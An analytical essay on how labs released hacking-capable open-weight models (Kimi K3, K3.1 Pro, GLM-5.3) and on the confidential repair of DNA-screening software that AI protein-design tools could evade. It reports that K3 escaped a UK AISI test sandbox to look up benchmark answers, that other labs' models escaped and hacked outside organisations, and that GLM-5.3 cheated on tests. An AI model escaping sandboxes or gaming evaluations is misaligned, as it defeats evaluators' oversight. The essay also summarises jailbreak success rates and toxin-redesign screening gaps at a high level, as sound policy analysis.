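A delay would have been expensive for Moonshot. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights lets other companies serve the model on their own hardware. Moonshot was therefore relying on the release to reach customers it couldn't serve itself. The political situation was also unfavourable to a delay. Beijing's city government was publicising the launch in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), and the White House accused Moonshot the same month of using banned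 Nvidia chips.

The findings did not make a strong case for stopping the release, either. K3 was well behind the best closed models and had finished only one easy range, once. I would not expect a company to abandon its main product plan over these results, and it is not obvious that this one should have.

A request for a shorter delay would have been easier to defend. Moonshot could have shared a private copy of the weights with UK AISI and delayed the public release by a few weeks, so that UK AISI could finish the full set of tests first.

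Defenders were better off with the public announcement, because private notice would have achieved little. The institutes had found that a free model would soon be able to break into some badly defended networks, rather than a secret flaw that someone could quietly patch, and no company can repair a neglected network in four days.

The businesses preparing to host K3 are an exception. K3 is too large for a home computer, and Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips, so many users would reach it through a hosting company. Moonshot was in contact with some of these companies. With a few days' warning, the hosts could have prepared filters and monitoring for their own services, which would have made casual misuse harder. CAISI had no comparable list of the businesses using DeepSeek.

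Retraining was the least realistic option. Four days might have been enough for some extra refusal training, but users could later undo it. Removing the ability itself would have meant repeating part of the training without the relevant data, then testing the model again.

UK AISI and CAISI mention no request for a delay and no private notice to Moonshot, hosting companies or defenders. Such conversations are often confidential, so either could still have happened.

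Launching a model as a service before releasing its weights is still a good idea, because outsiders can test the model while the developer has full control of it. But this protects people only if bad test results can delay the release of the weights. Moonshot had announced its deadline for releasing the weights before the institutes published anything.

*China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 7 August 2026) reported that Frontier Security, a US research company, had found that K3 escaped from a UK AISI sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. The company's chief executive called K3 "a very good hacking model" because it lacked guardrails. K3 had left the sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online, and did not try to break into other companies' websites. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also escaped test environments in the preceding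 weeks, and some of them had hacked outside organisations, so the episode doesn't show that K3 was unusually dangerous.

### Filtering the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot changed its approach for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and tried to limit the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights. The model is K3 with much more training. Moonshot launched it on 23 October 2026, again as a service first. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November, and they came out that month.

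*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the model learned to find and exploit security flaws. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at this as the extra training went on. It traced the improvement to security material in the general data for an intermediate stage of training, and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning stage, where a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks. Maier concludes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. That seems a little generous, given that the reinforcement learning included security tasks.

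Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without the removed data. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with the usual exploit protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to use the flaw to run arbitrary code.

The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). If so, the extra training added about 57 points, and filtering removed nine to ten of them, roughly a sixth of the gain.

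Independent tests also found a large increase. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. K3 scored 58% on a hacking benchmark called CyberGym-E2E, and K3.1 Pro scored 95%. On the firm's broader Cyber Index, the score rose from 41% to 64%.

These results suggest that K3 may have done badly in July simply because it had less of the training that later made K3.1 Pro so much better. The Decoder had suggested another explanation, which remains possible. It proposed that Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's models, as a White House adviser alleged, and that these answers contained little hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests.

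Moonshot defends the release by arguing that open weights should not push the absolute limit of hacking ability. It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that hacking ability should spread gradually and that defenders benefit, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

The argument about defenders is good. The three-month rule is weaker because it sets no upper limit on capability. If closed models became able to attack hospitals reliably, the rule would allow Moonshot to release an open-weight model with the same ability a few months later, without the monitoring that a closed developer can provide.

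The evidence on marginal risk is mixed. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. K3.1 Pro scored slightly lower with filtering, but would have scored higher without it. So on this one test, filtering prevented Moonshot from raising the level of hacking ability in open models. But on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, K3.1 Pro scored 64% and V4.1-Flash scored 57%.

Moonshot still deserves credit for measuring a dangerous ability before publishing the weights, trying to reduce it, and reporting a rather unflattering result. The result is useful evidence that removing security material late in training is not enough to keep a strong coding model from learning to hack. Much of hacking is reading code closely, running it and working out why it fails, and a model also learns these skills from ordinary programming. Filtering may work better for subjects that overlap less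 with everyday uses. Moonshot could also have filtered earlier stages of training or removed more material, though this would probably have weakened the coding ability it was selling.

### K3.1 Pro against defended networks

On 8 December, UK AISI published results for K3.1 Pro on three new cyber ranges with stronger security than its earlier ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June.

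One of the ranges, called Doing Life, imitates a small company that follows basic security advice. Every machine has real-time antivirus software, and the weaker login methods are disabled. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two. A difference of one run isn't meaningful, but the result makes K3's July scores much less reassuring. K3 had finished one run in ten on a network with no defensive software, and its successor sometimes got through a network with basic protections.

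*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. UK AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 but tested K3.1 Pro as Moonshot served it. K3.1 Pro refused nothing, so an attacker would not need to remove its safeguards.

Neither model completed the hardest range, Zero Energy. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two closed OpenAI models had already completed it. UK AISI judged that the lag between closed and open models had broadly held.

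UK AISI tested K3.1 Pro through the API, which had been open to customers since 23 October. The test did not require the weights, so in principle the institute could have started it while Moonshot could still withhold them. The results came out about a month after the weights did.

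## GLM-5.3: advanced hacking ability confirmed after release

Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, Z.ai, a Beijing company known in China as Zhipu, said publicly that the model was good at hacking. It announced the model on 14 August 2026, four weeks after the launch of Kimi K3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company wanted to test the model and strengthen its safeguards first. It then published the weights, and over the next two months outside testers confirmed the model's hacking ability.

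| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 and its weights |
| 8 July | CAISI completes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and holds back the weights |
| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its own assessment |
| 30 October | Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes a third |

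The release date of the weights is the least certain. EvoLink, a vendor that tracked the release, said it was planned for around 28 August. The weights were certainly out by 6 September, because *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) dates their release to more than a month before 6 October.

### Earlier warnings about GLM-5.2

Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, had already given people reason to expect this. Nine days after its release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported tests by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep. Both found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading US models at investigating security incidents and finding flaws. Graphistry said it was the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work. The nonprofit SaferAI also evaluated the model. Axios also reported some doubt about the quality of the AI-written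 exploits found in real use.

Government testers largely agreed with the companies. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6. The results for safeguards were mixed, and the model would help users develop exploits. AISI, the British institute, estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

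The warnings came too late to affect GLM-5.2, because Z.ai had published its weights on the first day. They could only influence what Z.ai did next and how defenders prepared. Z.ai treated GLM-5.3 more cautiously, but it isn't clear that outsiders were the reason. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected", which suggests that Z.ai was responding to its own tests.

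The British estimate was the most useful warning for defenders because it came close to a forecast. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release, in April 2026. Four to seven months later would be August to November, and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model of similar ability, arrived early in that range.

### What Z.ai found

Z.ai published scores on two hacking tests, which KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* compares with those of American models. In CyberGym, a model reads a program's source code, looks for flaws and checks that they are real. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, just above two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 (83.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). On ExploitBench, the browser test that the British and American institutes had given K3, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5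 scored 78.0%. GLM-5.3 was therefore as good as the best closed models at finding flaws but well behind them at turning flaws into exploits.

It had still improved enormously. Z.ai had more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score in about two months.

The company also tried the model on real software, with partners that included researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and Chinese security firms such as Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab (*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals*, 2026). They confirmed 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them in Android, Windows and macOS. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), the flaws also affected browser engines and network protocols, and some were about 40 years old.

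Reports disagree on how serious the flaws were. SC Media describes 1,097 of them as medium to high in severity, while Axios calls them critical and high. The difference matters because an attacker can often do little with a medium-severity flaw. Even by SC Media's description, the model found many flaws in software that people had been checking for decades.

### Flaws that a vendor can patch, and an ability that nobody can

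Z.ai had found two things that need different handling. One was a list of flaws in particular programs. The programs' vendors could patch these, so ordinary coordinated disclosure applied, even though a model had found them.

The other was the model's ability to find flaws, an ability that vendors cannot patch. Even if they repaired all 2,436 flaws, anyone with the weights could still use the model to look for more, in the repaired programs or in software outside those 269 projects.

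Repairs make the ability somewhat less dangerous. A given model can find only a limited number of flaws in a program, so defenders who search first leave fewer for attackers. But repairs protect only the people who install them. ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit known flaws, and a fully updated browser is safe from those. The victims would be people who update late, and there are usually many of them, as the PHP attacks in October showed.

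Z.ai told different people about the two findings. Its testing partners knew about at least some of the flaws first. On the day of the announcement it also opened a public Security Disclosure Ledger for flaws the model had found. EvoLink reports that Z.ai meant the ledger to feed coordinated disclosure, so that vendors would hear of a flaw before attackers used it. That can work if the public entries leave out the details until a patch exists. It is unclear how many vendors had received private reports by 14 August, or how many of the flaws had patches when the weights came out. The partners named in press reports are all Chinese, while Google, Microsoft and Apple maintain the three operating systems that those reports mention. (A vendor doesn't need to be a testing partner to receive a report, of course.)

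Releasing the weights also meant that other people could use GLM-5.3 to find the same unpatched flaws. Any secrecy Z.ai and the vendors had agreed on would have offered much less protection from the end of August. Security researchers commonly give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Z.ai held the weights for about 14 days, and each project had an average of nine flaws to fix. A large company might manage that, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

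Z.ai could have withheld the weights until vendors had patched the most serious flaws on the list. The delay would not have changed the model's hacking ability, but it would have prevented the first people to download the model from rediscovering flaws that Z.ai already knew about.

Z.ai told everyone about the ability at once, in the launch announcement. This was the right approach, and it gave defenders two weeks' notice that a strong hacking model would soon be free. Governments and security teams could use the time to patch faster, but they could not stop the release.

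### What the two-week delay could achieve

A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, welcomed the delay and believed that no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Moonshot had waited 11 days to publish K3's weights, but for technical preparation. Z.ai also deserves some credit for publishing its hacking scores, which it could have presented purely as a selling point.

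But the delay probably could not make the downloaded model much safer. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, describe three layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai designed them to tell attacks apart from legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching and authorised security testing. Only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights, and users can remove it.

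Two more weeks of work on the first two layers would therefore have protected only the service Z.ai runs for its own customers. Extra refusal training would have slowed down people who didn't know how to remove it or couldn't find a copy of the model with it already removed.

The delay was more useful as a chance for outside testing. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai limited the model to trusted partners at launch. Z.ai then opened the API to paying customers before it published the weights, so other testers could in principle have examined the model while Z.ai could still withhold the weights. But two weeks is very little time to arrange, run and publish a serious evaluation, and CAISI published its evaluation almost three weeks after the weights were released.

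Z.ai had also announced at the start how long the delay would last. A company that sets a release date before finishing its safety checks presumably expects to pass them. Moonshot's July deadline raised the same concern.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of writing exploits. Registration lets a company turn away a suspicious customer or cut one off later. Z.ai gave up both options when it published all 320 billion weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

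### The assessments by CAISI and Anthropic

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. GLM-5.2 had recently held the same position in Britain's tests. Some model always ranks first, so how worrying the ranking is depends on how good the best open-weight model has become at hacking.

Anthropic published a more direct measure on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared how often GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview could build a complete, working exploit on their own. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, figures that Blanco also reports.

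If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. The difference of 1.5 percentage points is well within the margin of error of about 4.6 points, so the test shows that the models are close but not which is better. The margin is wider if the attempts included many tries at the same few flaws, because those results aren't independent. In April, Anthropic considered this level of ability dangerous enough to restrict, and by September a model with it was available for anyone to download.

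A 12% success rate can still be a threat because a failed attempt costs an attacker very little. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash, a lighter version of the model, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an automated summary of an article in The Decoder.

This is the cost of one attack by the lighter model, not the average cost of an exploit. It excludes the time someone spent setting up the task, and costs would differ for someone running the weights on their own hardware. But even if a typical exploit cost ten times as much, about $200, almost any criminal could afford it.

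Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques in simulated attacks and got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious users could do.

I think the safeguard result is the less important of the two, because Le Fil IA reports that versions of GLM-5.3 with the safeguards removed were already circulating online. Someone who downloads one of these has no safeguards to bypass.

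### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had several reasons to like these findings. It sells access to closed models, and a free model of similar quality could take its customers. A report that open-weight models are dangerous might encourage governments to restrict them. The findings also suggest that Anthropic was right to restrict Mythos Preview and that Claude's safeguards work. OpenAI has similar interests. On 17 August, three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had posted a warning about open-weight models with strong hacking skills.

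Anthropic wanted GLM-5.3 to look dangerous, so its account needs confirmation, and there is a good deal of it on the main point. Z.ai, which wanted the model to look impressive, had described the same ability, advertising GLM-5.3 as better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws. Anthropic's account is also slightly awkward for Anthropic, because it tells customers that a free model nearly matches one the company won't sell them.

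CAISI reached its conclusion from its own tests, 12 days before Anthropic published. It isn't neutral about Chinese models, but its V4 evaluation included results favourable to DeepSeek, and other testers with less at stake agreed with it about GLM-5.3.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government information technology agency, published its evaluation on 30 October. It found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 is about 2.2 times its predecessor's. The research organisation Epoch AI ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on its index of hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

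AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on whole attacks. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. This way of counting is generous because one success in many tries earns the same credit as succeeding every time. It is reasonable for judging what a patient attacker might achieve, but a poor measure of reliability.

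In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) emphasises this part of the evaluation. Cheating can inflate a model's score, which is a reason for caution about any test that lets GLM-5.3 look things up. Z.ai evidently knew of the problem, since in at least one of its own tests it restricted the model's internet access to a few sites needed for installing tools. But results like Anthropic's are harder to fake than quiz answers, because a tester can check directly whether an exploit works.

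Some of Anthropic's claims still rest mostly on its own word. Anyone with the weights can repeat the GLM-5.3 tests, but repeating the full comparison requires access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also chose the techniques for testing the safeguards. It presumably knows the simple ones well and has prepared Claude for them, so a score of zero against its own models is weaker evidence than the same result from an outside tester.

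The choice of Mythos Preview for comparison deserves some suspicion too, because it makes Z.ai look closer to the leading models than it was. Anthropic's newer model, Mythos 5, beat GLM-5.3 by almost 24 points on ExploitBench. For judging danger, though, Mythos Preview is the right comparison, because Anthropic had considered a model at that level unsafe to release, and GLM-5.3 had reached that level or very nearly reached it.

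### The benefit to defenders

Z.ai does not appear to have replied publicly to Anthropic's report. At the launch, before the report, it had presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access that Mythos represented, according to Baptista and Chen. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them. Along with the model, it released OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws.

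Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit from the model. Their company's experience supports this, since the organisations in Project Glasswing had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Volunteers outside that group who maintain small but widely used programs had nothing comparable until GLM-5.3 came out. Open models are also often cheaper.

Most of these benefits didn't require publishing the weights. Z.ai could have offered OpenVuln and a cheap API to small teams, and kept the ability to cut off anyone who misused them. Companies that can't send their code to an outside service would have been worse off without the weights, as would researchers who want to modify the model for defensive work. But Z.ai's main example was the small team priced out of the best tools, which needed affordable access more than it needed the weights.

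Defenders also have more work to do with each flaw. They have to confirm it, write a fix that doesn't break anything, and get people to install it, whereas an attacker can try to use it immediately. So giving both sides the same model at the same time helps attackers more, at least at first. Over several years, defenders could well gain the advantage if they use such models to remove old flaws from the most important software.

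### The lack of known attacks

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thought people were more alarmed than the evidence justified. As Blanco reports, Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, although the weights had been available for more than a month. Lambert took this as a reason to doubt calls for a ban on open models.

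The objection has some force. If a free model could turn any amateur into a capable attacker overnight, one might have expected signs of it by then. Real attacks also involve choosing a victim, getting in, avoiding detection and making money, and a working exploit helps with only part of that. The earlier doubts about AI-written exploits seen in real use also support the objection.

However, a month is not long for criminals to adopt a new tool and for investigators to then work out what they used. Investigators can't get records from Z.ai of what people did with a copy of GLM-5.3 on a private server, and a finished exploit doesn't necessarily show which model wrote it. Attacks using GLM-5.3 could therefore be rare, or they could be happening without anyone being able to trace them to the model.

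## Protein-design tools: a hazard in open models that others could fix

Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 can use it to attack a badly defended network the same day. But a dangerous protein designed on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it, which usually starts with ordering DNA from a company. In the autumn of 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that free AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite dangerous ones so that these companies' screening software missed them. The tools stayed public, but secrecy still did some good because the researchers kept quiet while other people repaired the screening software.

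They called the work the Paraphrase Project. The main paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

### What DNA suppliers check

A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acids. Their order, called the sequence, determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein does. Cells build proteins from instructions in DNA, so a biologist who has designed a protein usually orders a piece of DNA that encodes it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes a scientist studying a protein that might help treat a rare neurological disorder, who sends the sequence to a supplier and receives a vial within days.

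Many suppliers screen these orders. Software compares each sequence with databases of known toxins and pathogens and flags close matches for review. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out that the comparison works only if a dangerous sequence still resembles something in the database.

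AI design tools make that less certain. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Bruce Wittmann, one of the two scientists who found the problem, compares them to an image generator. Asked for a cartoon of a dog playing fetch, it makes a new picture, but the picture still shows a dog. Similarly, a design tool can start from the shape of a known protein and propose new sequences that should fold into roughly the same shape. Some differ so much from the original that the software finds no close match.

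Suppliers couldn't add every variant to the database. An average protein has about 300 amino acids, which allows 20^300 possible sequences, or roughly 10^390. The software instead has to recognise looser resemblances without stopping thousands of harmless orders.

Screening had already adapted once to a similar change. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit in Geneva, recalled in the same podcast that biologists began rewriting DNA so that a different organism could make the same protein more efficiently. The rewritten DNA looked unfamiliar although the protein had hardly changed, so suppliers that had compared only DNA had to start comparing proteins too.

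### What the researchers tested

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a concrete example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity in October 2023. He and Wittmann used public tools to generate thousands of variants of the poison ricin, and asked two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), to screen them. Almost all passed. *The Tech*'s *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) puts the number of companies at four, but Microsoft names only these two. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, told *The Tech* that 10,000 variants went through it "like a hot knife through butter".

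One toxin is a narrow test, so the researchers expanded it to 72 proteins: 62 toxins, most of them under export controls or similar restrictions, and 10 viral proteins. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, they generated about 76,000 variants and ran them through four screening tools. The tools caught nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. Results differed a lot between tools, and Wittmann said some tools flagged barely any of even the most worrying variants.

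To decide which variants were worrying, the researchers used software to predict how each one would fold. They scored the confidence of each prediction and how closely the predicted shape matched the original protein. Variants that scored high on both were the most likely to have kept their harmful function, so missing one of them matters much more than missing a sequence that would probably fold into something useless.

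The makers of the screening software then updated it. Science News reports that the patched tools missed about 3% of variants, whereas almost all had got through in the earlier test.

The study was done entirely on computers, and nobody made any of the proteins. It showed that the software could miss redesigned sequences, but not that a customer could have obtained a working toxin, because a protein can have nearly the right shape and still not work. A later laboratory study investigated this using harmless proteins as stand-ins. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) describe its result as reassuring in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. The design tools may not be able to change a protein enough for patched software to miss it while keeping it working.

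The danger in 2023 may therefore have been smaller than the first results suggested. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist, told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried to order malicious proteins. But screening exists for the rare customer who does try, and the repair was small compared with the harm it might prevent.

### Ten months of confidential repairs

The researchers told different people at different times, starting with those who could measure the problem.

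| When | Who learned of the weakness | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Twist and IDT | Test their own screening |
| October 2023 | A few workshop attendees and US officials | Advise on secrecy and make introductions |
| From late 2023 | Makers of screening software | Write and test patches |
| About July 2024 | Members of the suppliers' industry group | Install the updated software |
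| December 2024 | The public, through a preprint | Discuss the general finding |
| October 2025 | Readers of *Science*, with sensitive data for approved researchers | Check the work and extend it |

Greg McKelvey, then a White House biosecurity official, brought the researchers' first write-up to the October workshop. Horvitz told The Tech that McKelvey said, "You probably don't want to distribute this." Horvitz then asked Microsoft's security staff how they handle a software flaw that attackers could use before anyone has a fix, and organised the response in the same way, with a small emergency team that kept the matter confidential and worked on a repair.

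Wittmann said that all the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. But that patch dealt with ricin, and the team did not yet know whether it would catch other redesigned proteins, so they built the larger test. This confidential work took ten months, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*.

It ended around July 2024, when the team briefed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of DNA suppliers that now has more than 40 members in 10 countries. The members learned about the weakness and where to get updated software at the same time. Diggans, who chairs the consortium, said members were grateful that the team had kept the weakness secret until there was a solution. Diggans also helped run the project, so this praise is not independent.

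Some suppliers had presumably gone about nine months without knowing that their screening had a gap. The first patch would have protected those that used one of the major platforms, even if nobody explained why it was needed. Any others would have benefited from a warning, because staff can check odd orders more closely before the software improves. Telling dozens of competing companies, though, would have made a leak more likely. The delay was defensible, but quietly warning more suppliers once the ricin patch existed might have been better.

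In its accounts, Microsoft doesn't mention asking the developers of the design tools to withdraw or change them. Doing so would have achieved little, since people already had copies. It is also very hard to build a protein-design tool that refuses dangerous work. A person can usually recognize a picture that an image generator should not have produced, but as Wittmann put it, "There is no bad protein." The same ability can be used to redesign a toxin or an enzyme for a medicine. Wittmann therefore thinks that safeguards belong mostly in the system around the models.

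### Why secrecy helped although the tools were public

Like DeepSeek and Kimi K3, the design tools could not be recalled. But the fault that mattered was in the screening software, which its makers could fix, so an embargo could last until the fix was ready. Once a supplier installs the update, the new version screens every later order, including those from attackers who kept an old copy of a design tool.

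The secret was also harder to rediscover than a model's hacking ability. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can test it in private as often as they like. Someone with a protein-design tool can also produce variants in private, but normally has to place an order to find out whether a supplier would notice them, and the order could reveal who they are. If Horvitz and Wittmann had published in October 2023, they would have told every such person that the order would probably go through.

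Secrecy offered only limited protection. The team estimated that people with the right tools and expertise could repeat the experiment within a few hours. It decided to bring such people into the project, since it could not keep the finding from them. Beal told Microsoft that it would be pointless to withhold the information from people who could already work it out, though that was no reason to give it to everyone else. A capable laboratory working for a hostile government might have found the same weakness without telling anyone, but it would have lost its advantage when the suppliers updated their software.

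So an embargo can still help after a model is public, if misuse depends on something that another party controls and can fix in time. That was true of the software flaws Z.ai found with GLM-5.3, but not of the model's ability to find more.

The protein case is only a partial exception. The patches made it harder to turn today's designs into DNA, but people can still use the tools to redesign toxins, and they can use better tools as these come out.

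### Controlled access to the sensitive data

The December 2024 preprint made the basic finding public after about 14 months, although Microsoft describes the whole project as confidential for two years. The rest of the delay concerned the details. According to Wittmann, finding and patching the problem took a couple of weeks, and deciding what to publish took a year and a half to two years.

The team received conflicting advice. Some experts thought researchers should never share information that might help someone engineer a pandemic, while others thought nobody could build defences without it. The peer reviewers at *Science* wanted details missing from the paper, and The Tech reports that the journal rejected the first version because nobody could have reproduced the work from it.

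The researchers decided what to publish by asking how much each piece of data would help someone who already had the public tools. They published whatever added little and sorted the rest into three tiers. The lowest tier contains the rewritten sequences, which would save an attacker from having to generate them. The next adds a record of which sequences the screening software caught, which is more dangerous because it would show an attacker which ones get through, something they can't safely test. The highest contains the code for the whole process.

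IBBIS controls access to all three. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use of the data, and a committee of experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. If a request is rejected, the applicant receives the reasons and can reply. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this indefinitely. Rules also cover releasing data once it is no longer dangerous and transferring it to another organisation if IBBIS closes.

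This would not have been possible with model weights that were already online. IBBIS can refuse an applicant because the data it holds has never been public, and it can relax the rules later if they prove too strict. Its control still depends on the people it approves, because a recipient who broke the agreement could leak the data and IBBIS could not get it back.

Withholding data also hinders science. Most readers of the paper can't check the sensitive parts, and the application for access may discourage researchers with unusual backgrounds. But publishing nothing would have been worse. Alexanian said that scientists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design found the work more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained data.

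Carter's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* proposes controlling access to the tools themselves when biosecurity experts worry about misuse. That could work for tools that developers have not yet released, but it comes too late for the ones the Paraphrase Project used. It would also go against common practice in the field, where developers typically share design tools openly, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026).

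### How well the patches have held up

In July 2026, Wittmann and colleagues published a harder test of the four patched tools, using 5,505 designs based on dangerous proteins and 1,036 harmless ones. The harmless designs are needed to measure false alarms, because software that flagged every order would catch every dangerous protein but be useless to a business.

The researchers measured both kinds of mistake with a single number, the Matthews correlation coefficient. If TP and TN are the dangerous and harmless designs that the software judges correctly, FP is the number of false alarms and FN is the number of dangerous designs it misses, then:

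MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect tool scores 1, random guessing scores about 0, and a tool that is always wrong scores −1. Suppose a tool checks 100 dangerous designs and 100 harmless ones, catches 90 of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 20 of the harmless ones. Its score is 7,000 divided by about 9,950, or roughly 0.70.

Two of the four tools did well without further changes. The third missed too many dangerous designs and the fourth raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. On one of the harder versions of the test, scores still ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. A supplier's protection therefore depends a good deal on which software it uses, and a tool that is good at catching natural toxins may not be good at catching redesigned ones.

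Wittmann and colleagues conclude that patched software is effective against the design tools in wide use. Several of them work for companies that sell screening software or DNA, so they had an interest in reaching this conclusion. But they also report the weak results, and they warn that current screening methods will fail if design tools become able to produce working proteins with very little resemblance to natural ones.

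The obvious replacement would be software that predicts what a protein does rather than what it resembles. Researchers have started work on this, but nothing is ready for use. Predicting function is hard even for scientists designing useful proteins, and a supplier would need to do it quickly for every order. Suppliers would probably have to rely in part on information about the customer and related orders.

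The 2023 patches could therefore become outdated. Diggans has suggested repeating the study every six months, and pointed out in 2025 that the design tools it used were already two years old. Each new weakness would need its own confidential fix, which might not always be available within two weeks.

### Suppliers that do not screen

The patched screening software helps only at companies that run it. In June 2026, Microsoft described screening as still mostly voluntary and uneven. The consortium's roughly 40 members have agreed to common practices, but a customer can look for a supplier outside the consortium.

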